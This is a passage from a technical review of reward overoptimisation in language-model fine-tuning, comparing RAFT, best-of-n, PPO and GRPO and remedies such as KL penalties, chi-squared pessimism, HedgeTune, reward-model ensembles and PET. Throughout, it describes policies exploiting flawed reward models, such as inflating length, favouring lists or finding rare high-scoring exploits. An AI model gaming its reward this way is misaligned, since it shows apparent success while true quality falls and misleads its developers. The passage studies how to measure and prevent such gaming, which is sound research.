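Dong and colleagues found that RAFT behaved better with K = 8 and penalty coefficients of up to 0.1. Stronger penalties kept it closer to the starting model but lowered the reward, from 2.14 without a penalty to 2.03 at 0.1. The difficulty may therefore arise only with small samples and strong penalties.

RLOO's higher reward at equal KL divergence does not prove that it is safe either, because that reward is the proxy. The win rates suggest that the gains were real, but Ahmadian and colleagues measured them at the checkpoint with the highest proxy reward and did not track true quality through training. They say that they did not study overoptimisation and call for a dedicated study of it in methods such as RAFT.

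### Reinforcement learning against best-of-n

Gao and colleagues did track true quality throughout their 2022 comparison of PPO with best-of-n. PPO needed far more KL divergence for the same effect, partly because each step modifies an already modified policy, and some of those changes don't increase the reward.

Plotting gold reward against proxy reward made the two methods' curves much more alike, but they crossed. Early in optimisation, PPO, the reinforcement learning method, needed a larger rise in proxy reward than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward. With further optimisation, it peaked at a higher gold reward than best-of-n ever reached in this experiment.

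Gao and colleagues do not explain the higher peak. The reason may be that training can make good answers common even if the starting model rarely writes them, whereas best-of-n must find them by chance.

*GRAM* (2025), which introduces a new type of reward model, reports that PPO exploited learned reward models more than best-of-n did. With the older reward models it tested, the score from a stronger judge began to fall early in PPO training while the proxy reward kept rising. This does not contradict the 2022 result, because a method can reach a higher peak in true quality and still end up worse if an ordinary training run continues further past that peak.

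### Why best-of-n results do not settle the case for RAFT

Best-of-n does not represent all filtering methods. RAFT, for example, differs from it in two ways that have opposite effects. RAFT repeats the selection, so T rounds of best-of-K in principle compound to best-of-Kᵀ. It also has to train a model to reproduce the selected behaviour, and that step loses much of the effect of selection.

The RAFT results show how large the loss can be. Selecting the best of 32 answers from the starting model gave an average reward of 3.43, which a policy that copied the selected answers perfectly would have matched after the first round. After 10 to 12 rounds with K = 32, the tuned policy scored 2.29. The comparison is rough because the two measurements used different sampling temperatures (settings that control how varied the answers are), but the whole training run seems to have gained less proxy reward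 than a single selection would have given.

Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, tested a single round. They drew eight answers per prompt from a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and fine-tuned it on the best ones. In theory, best-of-8 beats the starting model in 8/9, or 89%, of comparisons. Fine-tuning on the best answers alone was inefficient, and the resulting model was only marginally better than the starting model. Results came much closer to true best-of-8 when training also used the worst of each eight answers and taught the model to distinguish it from the best.

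*Learning to Choose or Choosing to Learn*, a theoretical study by Seamus, Raman and colleagues, also finds that neither approach can replace the other. It compares fine-tuning on good outputs with best-of-n using a learned reward model, on the task of generating strings of bits. If the available models include one that fits the task exactly, fine-tuning copes better with long responses. If none does, best-of-n can learn faster, depending on how the models fail to fit.

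The 2022 experiment therefore leaves open whether PPO would peak above RAFT.

### Four ways to make a fair comparison

Much of the disagreement comes from which quantity researchers hold equal when they compare methods. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare different algorithms, because a policy can increase it through changes unrelated to quality. Suppose tuning makes a model begin every answer with a harmless phrase that the starting model uses once in a thousand answers. This change alone adds log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, of KL divergence, as much as best-of-n with n of about 2,700. Compared at equal KL divergence, a method that makes such changes would misleadingly look inefficient while quality is rising and robust once quality starts to fall.

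KL divergence can also be a poor measure of changes that readers notice at once. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch compared their own method with direct alignment methods tuned to reach similar win rates. The direct alignment methods nearly doubled the average length of answers, and the estimated KL divergence did not reflect this change well. KL divergence still matters if the aim is to preserve the starting model's behaviour, and best-of-n does very well by that standard.

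Comparing the methods at equal proxy reward removes the effect of irrelevant movement away from the initial policy. It also comes closer to the question in dispute, which is which method delivers more true quality for the same apparent success. But the answer can depend on the level of proxy reward chosen. In the 2022 results, best-of-n had higher true quality at low proxy rewards, while PPO reached a higher peak.

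A third way to compare the methods is by the computation they use. Twelve rounds of RAFT with 2,048 prompts and K = 32 generate about 790,000 answers, after which the model generates only one answer per user request. Best-of-32 needs no training but generates 32 answers per request, so after about 25,000 requests it has generated more answers in total than RAFT. Dong and colleagues' RAFT run took about 7 hours, and their fastest PPO run took 8.7. Neither comparison measures how much each method exploits the reward model.

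Comparing methods at their best checkpoints is fairest if developers can measure true quality and stop in time. If they can't, the depth of the later decline matters more. These standards can conflict even within one experiment. With the weakest proxy in the RAFT-PPO test, RAFT's gold reward peaked much higher than PPO's, then fell significantly. RAFT therefore looks better if developers stop at the peak, but risky if they watch only the proxy.

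### RAFT against PPO and GRPO when a program checks the answer

Most recent comparisons use mathematics problems, where a program checks the final answer. The reward is then almost the same as the quality developers want, so a higher reward nearly always means real progress. These experiments show which method optimises better, but not which is safer when the reward is learned and flawed.

In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025), Xiong, Yao and colleagues, two of whom were lead authors on the RAFT paper, trained two language models with four answers per problem. Their version of RAFT keeps only the correct answers. RAFT++ adds PPO's clipping and a correction for training on answers from a slightly older policy. The table gives average accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems.

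| Method | Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion parameters | LLaMA-3.2, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

Plain RAFT nearly matched PPO, and RAFT++ nearly matched GRPO. These small gaps are less surprising given how similar the methods' updates are. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) points out that RAFT amounts to REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, with a reward of 1 for answers it keeps and 0 for those it discards.

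RAFT++ and GRPO differed more during training than in their final scores. RAFT++ learned faster at first, but it slowed at around iteration 100 and GRPO overtook it. Xiong and colleagues attribute the slowdown to a rapid fall in entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's outputs are. Training only on correct answers caused this fall, so the policy explored fewer ways of solving a problem. KL divergence from the starting model also rose faster under RAFT++ early in training, which counts against the claim that filtering always changes a model less.

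Some of GRPO's strength comes from a kind of filtering. When all the answers to a problem are wrong, their scores are equal and GRPO learns nothing from them. Plain REINFORCE would train against every one of those answers. Xiong and colleagues found that removing such problems from REINFORCE's training improved it more than any other change they tested. Dividing by the standard deviation of the scores added little.

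RAFT can fall well behind GRPO. In *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?*, Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on 1,800 school mathematics problems. On five sets of English problems, RAFT trailed GRPO by about one percentage point on average for two of the models. For the third, which has 0.5 billion parameters, RAFT lowered average accuracy from 19.8% to 8.7%, while GRPO raised it to 25.6%.

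The reward did not come from a flawed preference model, so this fall has a different cause from the exploits discussed so far. A version of GRPO that ignored below-average answers also left the 0.5-billion-parameter model worse than it started, at 17.0%. Carrino and colleagues conclude that models need negative feedback, although results from a single small model are weak evidence of how much harm training on positive examples alone can do.

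The largest gap appears in *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026), which used made-up counting problems and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The filtering method sampled all its answers from the starting model at once and trained on the correct ones. For each of three sets of training problems, Chaudhry tried nine combinations of filtering settings, but used a single GRPO recipe throughout. GRPO still led by 8.4 to 10.9 percentage points on test problems. In two of the three comparisons, each method generated 19,200 answers.

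Repeating the filtering helped, as expected from the argument for RAFT. On the set where GRPO led by 10.9 points, three rounds of sampling from the latest policy narrowed the gap by 3.2 points. GRPO sampled from a new policy at each of 300 steps and also learned from wrong answers, so the experiment does not show which of these advantages accounts for the rest of the gap.

GRPO mostly made the model more reliable. With 64 attempts per problem, the starting model solved 98% of a 100-problem sample, and the GRPO models solved about 96%. Making occasional answers much more frequent is valuable when a program confirms that they are correct, but with a learned reward model, GRPO could make occasional exploits much more frequent too.

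RAFT's early loss of variety might therefore limit the damage in some runs, because a policy that explores less finds fewer new exploits. But it could equally keep the policy using an exploit it has already found, as nearly happened with the emoji. Testing this would require comparing RAFT with RLOO or GRPO on the same learned reward model and measuring true quality throughout.

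## Whether staying close to the starting model prevents the decline

Developers can limit how far any algorithm moves the policy from the starting model. They usually train reward models on answers similar to the starting model's, so the scores should be most reliable on such answers. They hope that a policy that stays close to the starting model will keep gaining true reward as its proxy reward rises.

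Most developers use a KL penalty to keep the policy close to the starting model. But exploits of the reward model spread when the policy makes a very rare answer much more common, and KL divergence can stay small while this happens.

### The KL penalty in the 2022 experiments

Gao and colleagues ran most of their PPO experiments without a KL penalty. In one set, they added penalties of different strengths, using a policy and a proxy reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. A stronger penalty made the gold reward level off earlier, but at any given KL divergence the gold reward was the same with or without a penalty. They therefore likened the penalty to stopping an unpenalised run early.

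The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence. This is expected, because the exact solution of the penalised objective has the highest proxy reward of any policy at the same divergence. But the gold reward did not rise with it, so the gap between the two scores widened.

Gao and colleagues warned that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings developers choose before training. If the result holds elsewhere, developers could save checkpoints from one unpenalised run instead of training a separate policy for each value of β. PPO also limits each update, which indirectly slows the drift from the starting model. This indirect effect seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty, and Gao and colleagues did not know why.

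### How a small divergence can hide a large error

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked whether a KL penalty can work even in principle. As in the earlier discussion of noise, let the proxy reward be S = R + Z, where R is the true reward and Z is the error. What matters is how often the starting model's answers have very large errors. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding z shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so that

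exp(tz) × P(Z > z) → ∞ for every t > 0.

Otherwise it is light-tailed, like the normal and exponential distributions. A distribution with P(Z > z) = 1/z³ for z above 1 is heavy-tailed.

Suppose a tuned policy copies the starting model, except that answers with errors above a threshold z have a total probability of 10/z. The table shows the KL divergence for two error distributions.

| Threshold z | Share of the policy's answers above z | KL if P(Z > z) = 1/z³ | KL if P(Z > z) = exp(−z) |
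|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.67 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.94 nats |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 nats | 9.99 nats |

The average proxy reward rises by about 15 points in every heavy-tailed case and 10 points in every light-tailed case. If error is independent of quality, the true reward does not change. With heavy tails, the policy can therefore achieve the same false gain while diverging arbitrarily little from the starting model.

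The reason is the main term of the KL divergence, p × log(p/q), where p is the probability of large errors under the tuned policy and q is their probability under the starting model. As z grows, p shrinks in proportion to 1/z. Under the heavy tail, log(p/q) grows only like log z, so the product approaches zero, but under the exponential tail it grows roughly in proportion to z, so the product stays near 10.

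Kwa and colleagues proved that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting model and has a finite average, then for any target and any KL divergence above zero, some policy has an average proxy reward above that target at that divergence. If the true reward is light-tailed, its average approaches the starting model's level as the divergence approaches zero. They call this combination of high proxy reward and almost no gain in true reward catastrophic Goodhart. The proof does not require error to be independent of quality.

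The good news for light-tailed errors does require independence. The exact solution of the penalised objective multiplies each answer's probability by

exp(S/β) = exp(R/β) × exp(Z/β).

If R and Z are independent, the second factor has the same average at every level of true reward, and it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. The expected true reward is then

E₀[R × exp(R/β)] / E₀[exp(R/β)],

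where E₀ is an average over the starting model's answers. A perfect reward model would give exactly the same result. Lowering β therefore keeps raising the true reward, and Kwa and colleagues proved that it grows without limit if the true reward has no upper bound. The cancellation works only if the average of exp(Z/β) is finite. For heavy-tailed errors it is infinite at every β, and the penalised objective has no maximum.

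Switching from a KL penalty to filtering does not avoid the problem. Kwa and colleagues also studied a policy that picks at random from all answers scoring above a threshold, assuming that error and quality are independent. As the threshold rises, true reward falls back to the starting model's average if the errors are heavy-tailed enough. It grows without limit if the errors are light-tailed enough and true reward is unbounded.

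These theorems show that bad policies exist, but they don't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary penalised training would more likely raise both the proxy reward and the KL divergence. They see more danger in holding the divergence at a fixed target, because a policy could then keep gaining proxy reward by making rare exploits more extreme while neglecting its other answers. That argument rests on a toy model. A reward with an upper limit rules out catastrophic Goodhart, but the limit can itself distort the goal. For example, a stock-trading system with a capped reward has no incentive to seek very large gains or avoid very large losses.

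### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues then tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model built on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The Pythia model's scores and Starling's scores for the Llama texts looked roughly normal. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous because of an outlier. Kwa and colleagues gave more weight to the Llama texts because nobody starts training from a policy that writes random tokens.

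Random sampling rarely reaches the most extreme scores, so they also searched for high-scoring sequences by repeatedly changing tokens. The best sequence they found scored 2.24 with Starling, against an average of 0.33, but its log-probability under the Llama model was about −1,340. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the starting model and gain only about 0.02 points of proxy reward.

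This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences and measured scores rather than errors. Light-tailed scores suggest that the errors are light-tailed too, but don't prove it.

Light-tailed errors that are independent of quality should not cause overoptimisation, yet Gao and colleagues observed it. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the errors probably depend on quality, although OpenAI's reward models may also have had heavier tails than the open models.

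They give an example of how dependence can do harm. True reward is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Answers within one standard deviation of the average have normal errors with a variance of 4, and all other answers have no error. The errors average zero at every quality level, but the highest scores come almost entirely from middling answers. As selection gets stronger, the expected true reward approaches 1 instead of growing without limit. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but within the middling range selection still favours the better answers.)

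A KL penalty therefore cannot guarantee good results even with light tails, and Kwa and colleagues argue that the penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked so far.

### A penalty that reacts to rare answers

KL divergence is the average, over the tuned policy's answers, of the logarithm of π(y|x)/π₀(y|x), the ratio of an answer's probability after tuning to its probability before. The chi-squared divergence uses the ratio without the logarithm. In the form that Huang and colleagues use, it equals (C − 1)/2, where C is the average ratio over the same answers. In the heavy-tailed example above, raising the threshold reduced the KL divergence from 1.06 to 0.02 nats but increased the chi-squared divergence from about 5,000 to 500,000.

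*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) extends this idea to the Rényi divergences, which include log C as the order-2 case. It proves that capping a Rényi divergence of order above 1 limits the possible gain in proxy reward, even for some heavy-tailed rewards. This rules out unlimited false gains but does not ensure that the true reward rises.

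Huang and colleagues apply the chi-squared penalty when choosing among sampled answers, without training the policy. The exact solution of their objective is

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × max( 0, (r(x, y) − λ)/β ),

where λ is a cut-off that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Answers that score below λ get no probability. Above it, an answer's weight grows in a straight line with its score, whereas the KL penalty makes it grow exponentially. Their method, inference-time pessimism, approximates this distribution as follows:

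1. Draw n answers from the starting model and score them.
2. Find the λ at which max(0, (r − λ)/β) averages 1 over these answers. This gives each answer its weight.
3. Calculate the largest possible weight, (R_max − λ)/β, where R_max is the highest possible reward.
4. Go through a set of n answers in turn, accepting each with probability equal to its weight divided by the largest possible weight. Return the first one accepted.
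5. If none is accepted, return one more random answer. (In their experiments, Huang and colleagues used best-of-n here and reused the answers from step 1 in step 4.)

The three-answer example, in which 0.1% of answers are exploits, shows the effect. The table gives the exact solution, which the method approaches as n grows.

| β | Good | Exploit | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 59.9% | 0.4% | 0.80 |
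| 0.1 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 97.5% | 2.5% | 0.98 |
| 0.001 | 79.6% | 20.4% | 0.80 |

The best result here is 0.99, compared with 0.97 for best-of-n and 0.95 for the KL penalty. A very small β still allows exploits, so the choice of β matters. With β fixed, however, drawing more samples does not make exploits dominate.

Huang and colleagues proved a guarantee of this kind. With enough samples, and up to a constant factor, the regret is at most

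√(C × ε²) + β × C + ε²/β,

where C now measures how well the starting model covers a better policy's answers and ε² is the reward model's mean squared error. The bound does not get worse as n grows, unlike the one for best-of-n. Setting β = ε/√C makes all three terms equal, and no method that relies only on samples and their scores can guarantee a better rate. In practice, developers rarely know C or ε.

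The experiments on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared pessimism at its best β with best-of-8,192. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to each starting model, for the smallest reward model tested (OpenAssistant's, with 1.4 billion parameters) and the largest (ArmoRM).

| Starting model | Smallest: best-of-n | Smallest: pessimism | Largest: best-of-n | Largest: pessimism |
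|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6 | +0.9 | +13.1 | +12.4 |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1 | +0.3 | +5.9 | +4.8 |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1 | +4.2 | +63.7 | +53.2 |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4 | +5.2 | +30.5 | +29.7 |

With the weak reward model, pessimism prevented the losses, although the gains for the two Phi models were smaller than their standard errors. With the strong reward model, it reduced accuracy somewhat, especially for Mistral. Huang and colleagues plotted the scores for one problem and found that ArmoRM gave its highest scores only to correct answers. Best-of-n therefore could not exploit the reward model on that problem, and pessimism could only reduce accuracy.

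The comparison also favours pessimism, because Huang and colleagues chose the best β but fixed n at 8,192. When they tuned n as well, the two methods performed about equally.

### When the goal is to win comparisons

Sriraman and Block (2026) argue in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that the case against best-of-n depends on how researchers measure success. Huang and colleagues measured success by average true reward and the reward model's quality by its squared error. But reward models learn from comparisons, and evaluators often report how frequently one model's answers beat another's.

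Sriraman and Block therefore use two different measures:

- The goal is the win rate, the probability that the chosen answer is truly better than a random answer from the starting model. A tie counts as half a win.
- The error, ε_pw, is the share of random pairs that the reward model puts in the wrong order. A pair counts as half an error if only one of the two rewards is tied.

They proved that, up to a constant factor, best-of-n falls short of a better policy's win rate by at most

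n × ε_pw × log(1/ε_pw) + E_M, with M = n / log(1/ε_pw).

E_M is the total, over all answers, of the probability that the better policy assigns beyond M times the starting model's probability. It shrinks as n grows, because more samples make it easier to find what the better policy would write. The first term grows with n, because more samples also expose more errors. When n is chosen optimally, no other method that uses only samples and scores can guarantee a better win rate, apart from a logarithmic factor.

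A large n still makes exploits more likely. To counter this, Sriraman and Block draw n answers, keep the top n/M by proxy reward, and return one of those at random. No answer can then become much more than M times as likely as under the starting model, however large n is. In the three-answer example with n = 1,000 and M = 10, this rule picks from the top 100 answers and returns an exploit about 1% of the time, compared with 63% for best-of-1,000. M still needs tuning, because with M = 1,000 and a large n, the rule would almost always return an exploit.

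The two papers are consistent. Suppose exploits in the example had a true reward of −100 instead of 0, perhaps because they give dangerous advice. A policy that writes exploits 1% of the time and good answers otherwise would then have an average true reward of −0.01 instead of 0.99. Its win rate would still be 89%, because a lost comparison counts the same whether the answer is slightly worse or disastrous. Huang and colleagues' worst cases involve rare answers with large errors, which hardly affect the win rate.

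The change in error measure also matters, because squared error can be large even when the ranking is right, whereas pairwise error counts only ranking mistakes. However, a small pairwise error does not guarantee a high average reward.

When answers are either right or wrong, win rate and average reward amount to the same goal, and both papers find tuned best-of-n close to optimal. For open-ended answers, win rate is a reasonable goal if the worst outcome is a slightly less helpful reply. If a few answers could do serious harm, average reward is the better measure, and the case for more cautious selection is stronger. The chi-squared method can in turn do much worse than Sriraman and Block's rule on win rate, so neither is best for every purpose.

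Both guarantees cover only a single selection. If a filtering method used the top-10% rule in every round, the effect would compound as it does under RAFT, and a model that copied the selected outputs perfectly would produce only exploits after three rounds.

### Choosing n, the penalty or the number of rounds

Each of these methods has a setting that someone must choose, and the proxy reward alone cannot show where true quality peaks. HedgeTune, from *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, chooses this setting with a one-time calibration on answers that have both proxy and true scores. The true scores can come from a stronger but more expensive judge.

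For best-of-n, HedgeTune converts each proxy score into a rank u between 0 and 1 and estimates q(u), the average true reward at that rank. Best-of-n selects rank u with density n × uⁿ⁻¹. The expected true reward stops rising where its derivative with respect to n is zero:

∫ q(u) × (1 + n log u) × uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0, integrated from 0 to 1.

HedgeTune solves this equation numerically and rounds n to a whole number. In the three-answer example, the solution is n = 21. The method assumes that the curve has one peak, but earlier examples showed that this is not always true.

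The calibration set must also be large enough to contain the exploits. If they make up one answer in a thousand, a random set of 500 answers has a 61% chance of containing none. The estimated true reward would then keep rising with further optimisation, and HedgeTune would find no stopping point. The set would need about 3,000 answers to have a 95% chance of including at least one exploit.

HedgeTune can also tune soft best-of-n, which draws n answers and picks one with probability proportional to exp(r/temperature). According to *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), a temperature near zero gives ordinary best-of-n, while a very high one gives a random answer. As n grows, the result approaches the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective, with the temperature in place of β. Lower temperatures can require far more samples. For rewards between 0 and 1, the paper's bound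 guarantees a result within 0.01 nats of that solution with about 28 samples at a temperature of 1, but with about 550,000 at 0.1.

Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, found that this softer selection reduces overoptimisation, especially when the reward model is poor. The HedgeTune experiments also support this. In one, the researchers took 60,000 answers to a single prompt and reversed the relationship between proxy and true reward among the top scorers. Even when they reversed it for only the top 5%, soft best-of-n with a tuned temperature achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from around n = 50.

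A second experiment used trained proxy reward models and a gold model, with 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Tuning found the peak in gold reward whenever there was one. When a proxy conflicted with the gold reward throughout, the best setting ignored the proxy and returned a random answer. The researchers note that developers without gold scores can still use ordinary hyperparameter search, trying several settings and comparing the results.

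Choosing a KL penalty for reinforcement learning takes more work. Each value of β requires its own training run, and developers must then judge answers from every resulting policy. Early stopping needs only one run, but someone must judge new answers at each checkpoint. Measuring a win rate with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 2,500 comparisons, so ten checkpoints would need 25,000.

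Signals that are easier to obtain are less reliable. In the 2022 experiments, the gold reward fell while the proxy was still climbing, so stopping when the proxy curve flattened, as the RAFT results suggested, would have been too late. Developers can also stop at a preset KL divergence without judging any answers during the run, but they need true-quality data from earlier, similar runs to choose that limit.

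HedgeTune does not cover RAFT, because it is calibrated on the starting model's answers and each RAFT round draws from a new policy. If fine-tuning reproduced the selected answers perfectly, a developer could find the best n and stop when Kᵀ reached it, where K is the number of answers per prompt and T is the number of rounds. Since fine-tuning is imperfect in practice, it is safer to judge fresh answers after every round and keep the best policy.

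A smaller K makes it easier to stop near the peak. In the three-answer example, perfect rounds with K = 10 jump past the peak and never do better than 0.94. With K = 2, four rounds are equivalent to best-of-16 and reach 0.97, but the developer has to judge answers four times.

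## Whether better reward models prevent the decline

Penalties, early stopping and cautious selection leave the reward model's errors in place but limit how far a policy can exploit them. Many researchers would rather correct the errors. In the translation experiments, He and colleagues turned a large loss of quality into a gain by correcting the reward alone. Such a correction should help every method that uses the reward model, whereas developers have to set a stopping rule separately for each method.

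A remedy removes the decline only if it corrects the reward model's errors among the highest-scoring answers, including kinds of answer nobody has seen yet. Higher average accuracy may only make these errors rarer, and stronger optimisation will eventually reach the ones that remain.

### Ensembles

An ensemble is a group of reward models that all score the same answer. An exploit that one model overrates may get a sensible score from the others. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same comparisons but with different random seeds, which changed the initial values of the final layer and the order of the training examples. They combined the scores in three ways:

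- Mean scoring takes the average.
- Worst-case scoring takes the lowest score.
- Uncertainty-weighted scoring takes the average and subtracts λ times the variance of the scores, where λ sets the price of disagreement.

The table applies these rules to three invented answers, each scored by three reward models, with λ = 0.5.

| Answer | Three scores | Mean | Worst-case | Uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
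| Good answer | 1.8, 2.0, 2.2 | 2.00 | 1.80 | 1.99 |
| Exploit that one model overrates | 5.0, 1.0, 0.6 | 2.20 | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| Exploit that all three overrate | 2.9, 3.0, 3.1 | 3.00 | 2.90 | 3.00 |

Mean scoring ranks the first exploit above the good answer because one large error outweighs two reasonable scores. The other two rules rank that exploit last. All three rules rank the second exploit first.

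Coste and colleagues tested the rules with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, 44-million-parameter proxies and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. With best-of-n and clean labels, all three rules avoided overoptimisation and raised the final gold reward by up to about 30% over the average single reward model. They then reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators. The gain grew to as much as 75%, but gold reward peaked and then fell under mean scoring, though not under the other two rules.

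Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in PPO. Without a KL penalty, worst-case and uncertainty-weighted scoring reduced the fall in gold reward but did not eliminate it. Adding a penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented the fall without noticeably reducing performance. With noisy labels, a single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 to prevent the fall, and the final gold reward was much lower. Ensembles also helped when the proxy reward models had 1.3 billion parameters, nearly as many as the policy, so their benefit adds to that of larger reward models.

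These results suggest that better reward models prevent the decline in best-of-n and partly prevent it in PPO. However, the best-of-n tests stopped at 12,500 answers per prompt, so exploits much rarer than one in 12,500 answers would seldom have appeared.

### Errors that every member shares

Ensembles fail when all the members make the same mistake. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, looked for such mistakes in reward models trained on human comparisons instead of a gold model's labels. They trained language models from scratch with five random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models for every task and model size. They then compared two kinds of five-member ensemble. In a fine-tuning ensemble, all the members come from the same pretrained language model, as in the experiments of Coste and colleagues. In a pretraining ensemble,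 each member comes from a different pretrained model.

Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero point, so when separate models are combined by taking the lowest score, that score might come from a model that scores everything low. Eisenstein and colleagues added a small training penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which keeps the scores centred near zero.

More diverse ensembles of reward models gave better results. On summaries of Reddit posts, best-of-n with the largest single reward models beat the starting model in 85.3% of comparisons on average, according to a bigger reward model, compared with 87.3% for fine-tuning ensembles and 90% for pretraining ensembles. Under PPO, the bigger model's score sometimes fell while the proxy reward rose. This happened most often with single reward models, in many cases with fine-tuning ensembles, and only at the smallest size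 with pretraining ensembles.

But the bigger reward model had learned from the same comparisons as the proxies. When Eisenstein and colleagues used PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen those comparisons, as a judge, they found more exploitation under PPO. They also identified several habits that spread even with a pretraining ensemble:

- About 8% of the assistant answers in the human comparisons were lists, among preferred and rejected answers alike. After PPO, about half of the policy's answers were.
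- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and the longest passage shared with the original post also doubled.
- When the reward measured only whether a summary was consistent with its source, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

All the ensemble members gave these answers high scores, so comparing their scores did not reveal a problem. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles capture uncertainty well when the choice between two answers is close, but that all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction when answers look very different from the training data. Optimisation pushes the policy towards such answers.

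This may also explain why Coste and colleagues saw better results. Their gold model was a reward model trained on preference data. If it overrated lists or long answers as the proxies did, producing more of them would have counted as an improvement.

The two papers' results also differ on mean scoring, which Eisenstein and colleagues found was usually at or near the best of the rules they tried. However, their best-of-n tests used at most 64 answers, or about 3.2 nats. With so few answers, a single large scoring error is less likely to determine which one is chosen than with 12,500.

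Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) explain the limit mathematically in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*. They assume that the reward models are produced independently by the same training process, that their scores are bounded, and that the policy is the exact optimum under a KL penalty. As the number of models k grows, optimising their average score approaches the result of optimising the average over every model the process could produce. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. If that overall average equals the true reward, the ensemble removes the harm. But if the process tends to produce models that overrate lists, a larger ensemble only reproduces that bias more exactly.

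Even in the favourable case, the bound offers little protection when the penalty is weak, because it contains a factor that can be as large as exp(2B/β)/β, where B is the largest possible score and β is the penalty coefficient. With B = 1 and β = 0.1, this factor can reach almost 5 billion.

None of these experiments used an ensemble with RAFT, but the three-answer example suggests what would happen. Suppose an ensemble scores 95% of the exploits correctly, and all its members overrate the other 5%. The overrated exploits then make up one answer in 20,000 instead of one in 1,000. The table shows the true reward if each round selects the best of 10 answers and fine-tuning copies the selection perfectly.

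| RAFT round | Equivalent n | Single reward model | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.00 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Making exploits 20 times rarer raises true reward under best-of-1,000 from 0.37 to 0.95, but under RAFT with K = 10 it delays the decline by only about 1.3 rounds. Testing only best-of-1,000 could therefore make the problem look solved. In general, making exploits m times rarer delays the decline under RAFT by about log m / log K rounds.

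### Pessimistic reward fine-tuning

Another approach is to look for overrated answers while the reward model is still in training. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, call their version pessimistic reward fine-tuning, or PET. It works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary reward model on human comparisons.
2. For a batch of prompts, draw n answers from the starting model and select the one with the highest score.
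3. Update the reward model to lower the scores of the selected answers relative to those of a reference policy's answers, while still fitting the human comparisons.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then tune a policy against the finished reward model.

Step 3 minimises

average r(selected answers) − average r(reference answers) + β × Bradley-Terry loss,

where β here sets how closely the reward model must fit the comparisons. If the comparisons support an answer's high score, lowering it makes the Bradley-Terry loss worse, so the score tends to survive. A high score with no such support can fall freely.

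This is a form of adversarial training, in which one model is trained to defeat another. Such training is often unstable because both models keep changing. PET avoids training the adversary by using best-of-n instead. No other way of selecting from n samples of the starting model gets a higher average score from the same reward model, so best-of-n is the strongest adversary of this kind.

Xu and colleagues tested PET on summaries of Reddit posts, using policies and reward models with about a billion parameters. A larger language model compared the summaries with human-written ones. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each policy won and, where reported, its KL divergence from the reference policy. The starting model won 25.6%.

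| Method | Ordinary reward model | PET reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 28.4 | 38.2 |
| Best-of-64 | 32.0 | 39.2 |
| Best-of-128 | 34.2 | 36.8 |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 40.2 (9.2 nats) | 36.0 (11.6 nats) |
| PPO without a KL penalty | 7.2 (192.6 nats) | 40.8 (114.0 nats) |

The last row is the best evidence for PET. Without a penalty, PPO ruined the policy with the ordinary reward model but produced good summaries with the PET one. Yet ordinary PPO with a KL penalty did almost as well, at 40.2%, so on this task PET mostly replaced the penalty. The best-of-n results are weaker evidence about overoptimisation, because the ordinary reward model's win rate was still rising at n = 128, leaving no decline to prevent.

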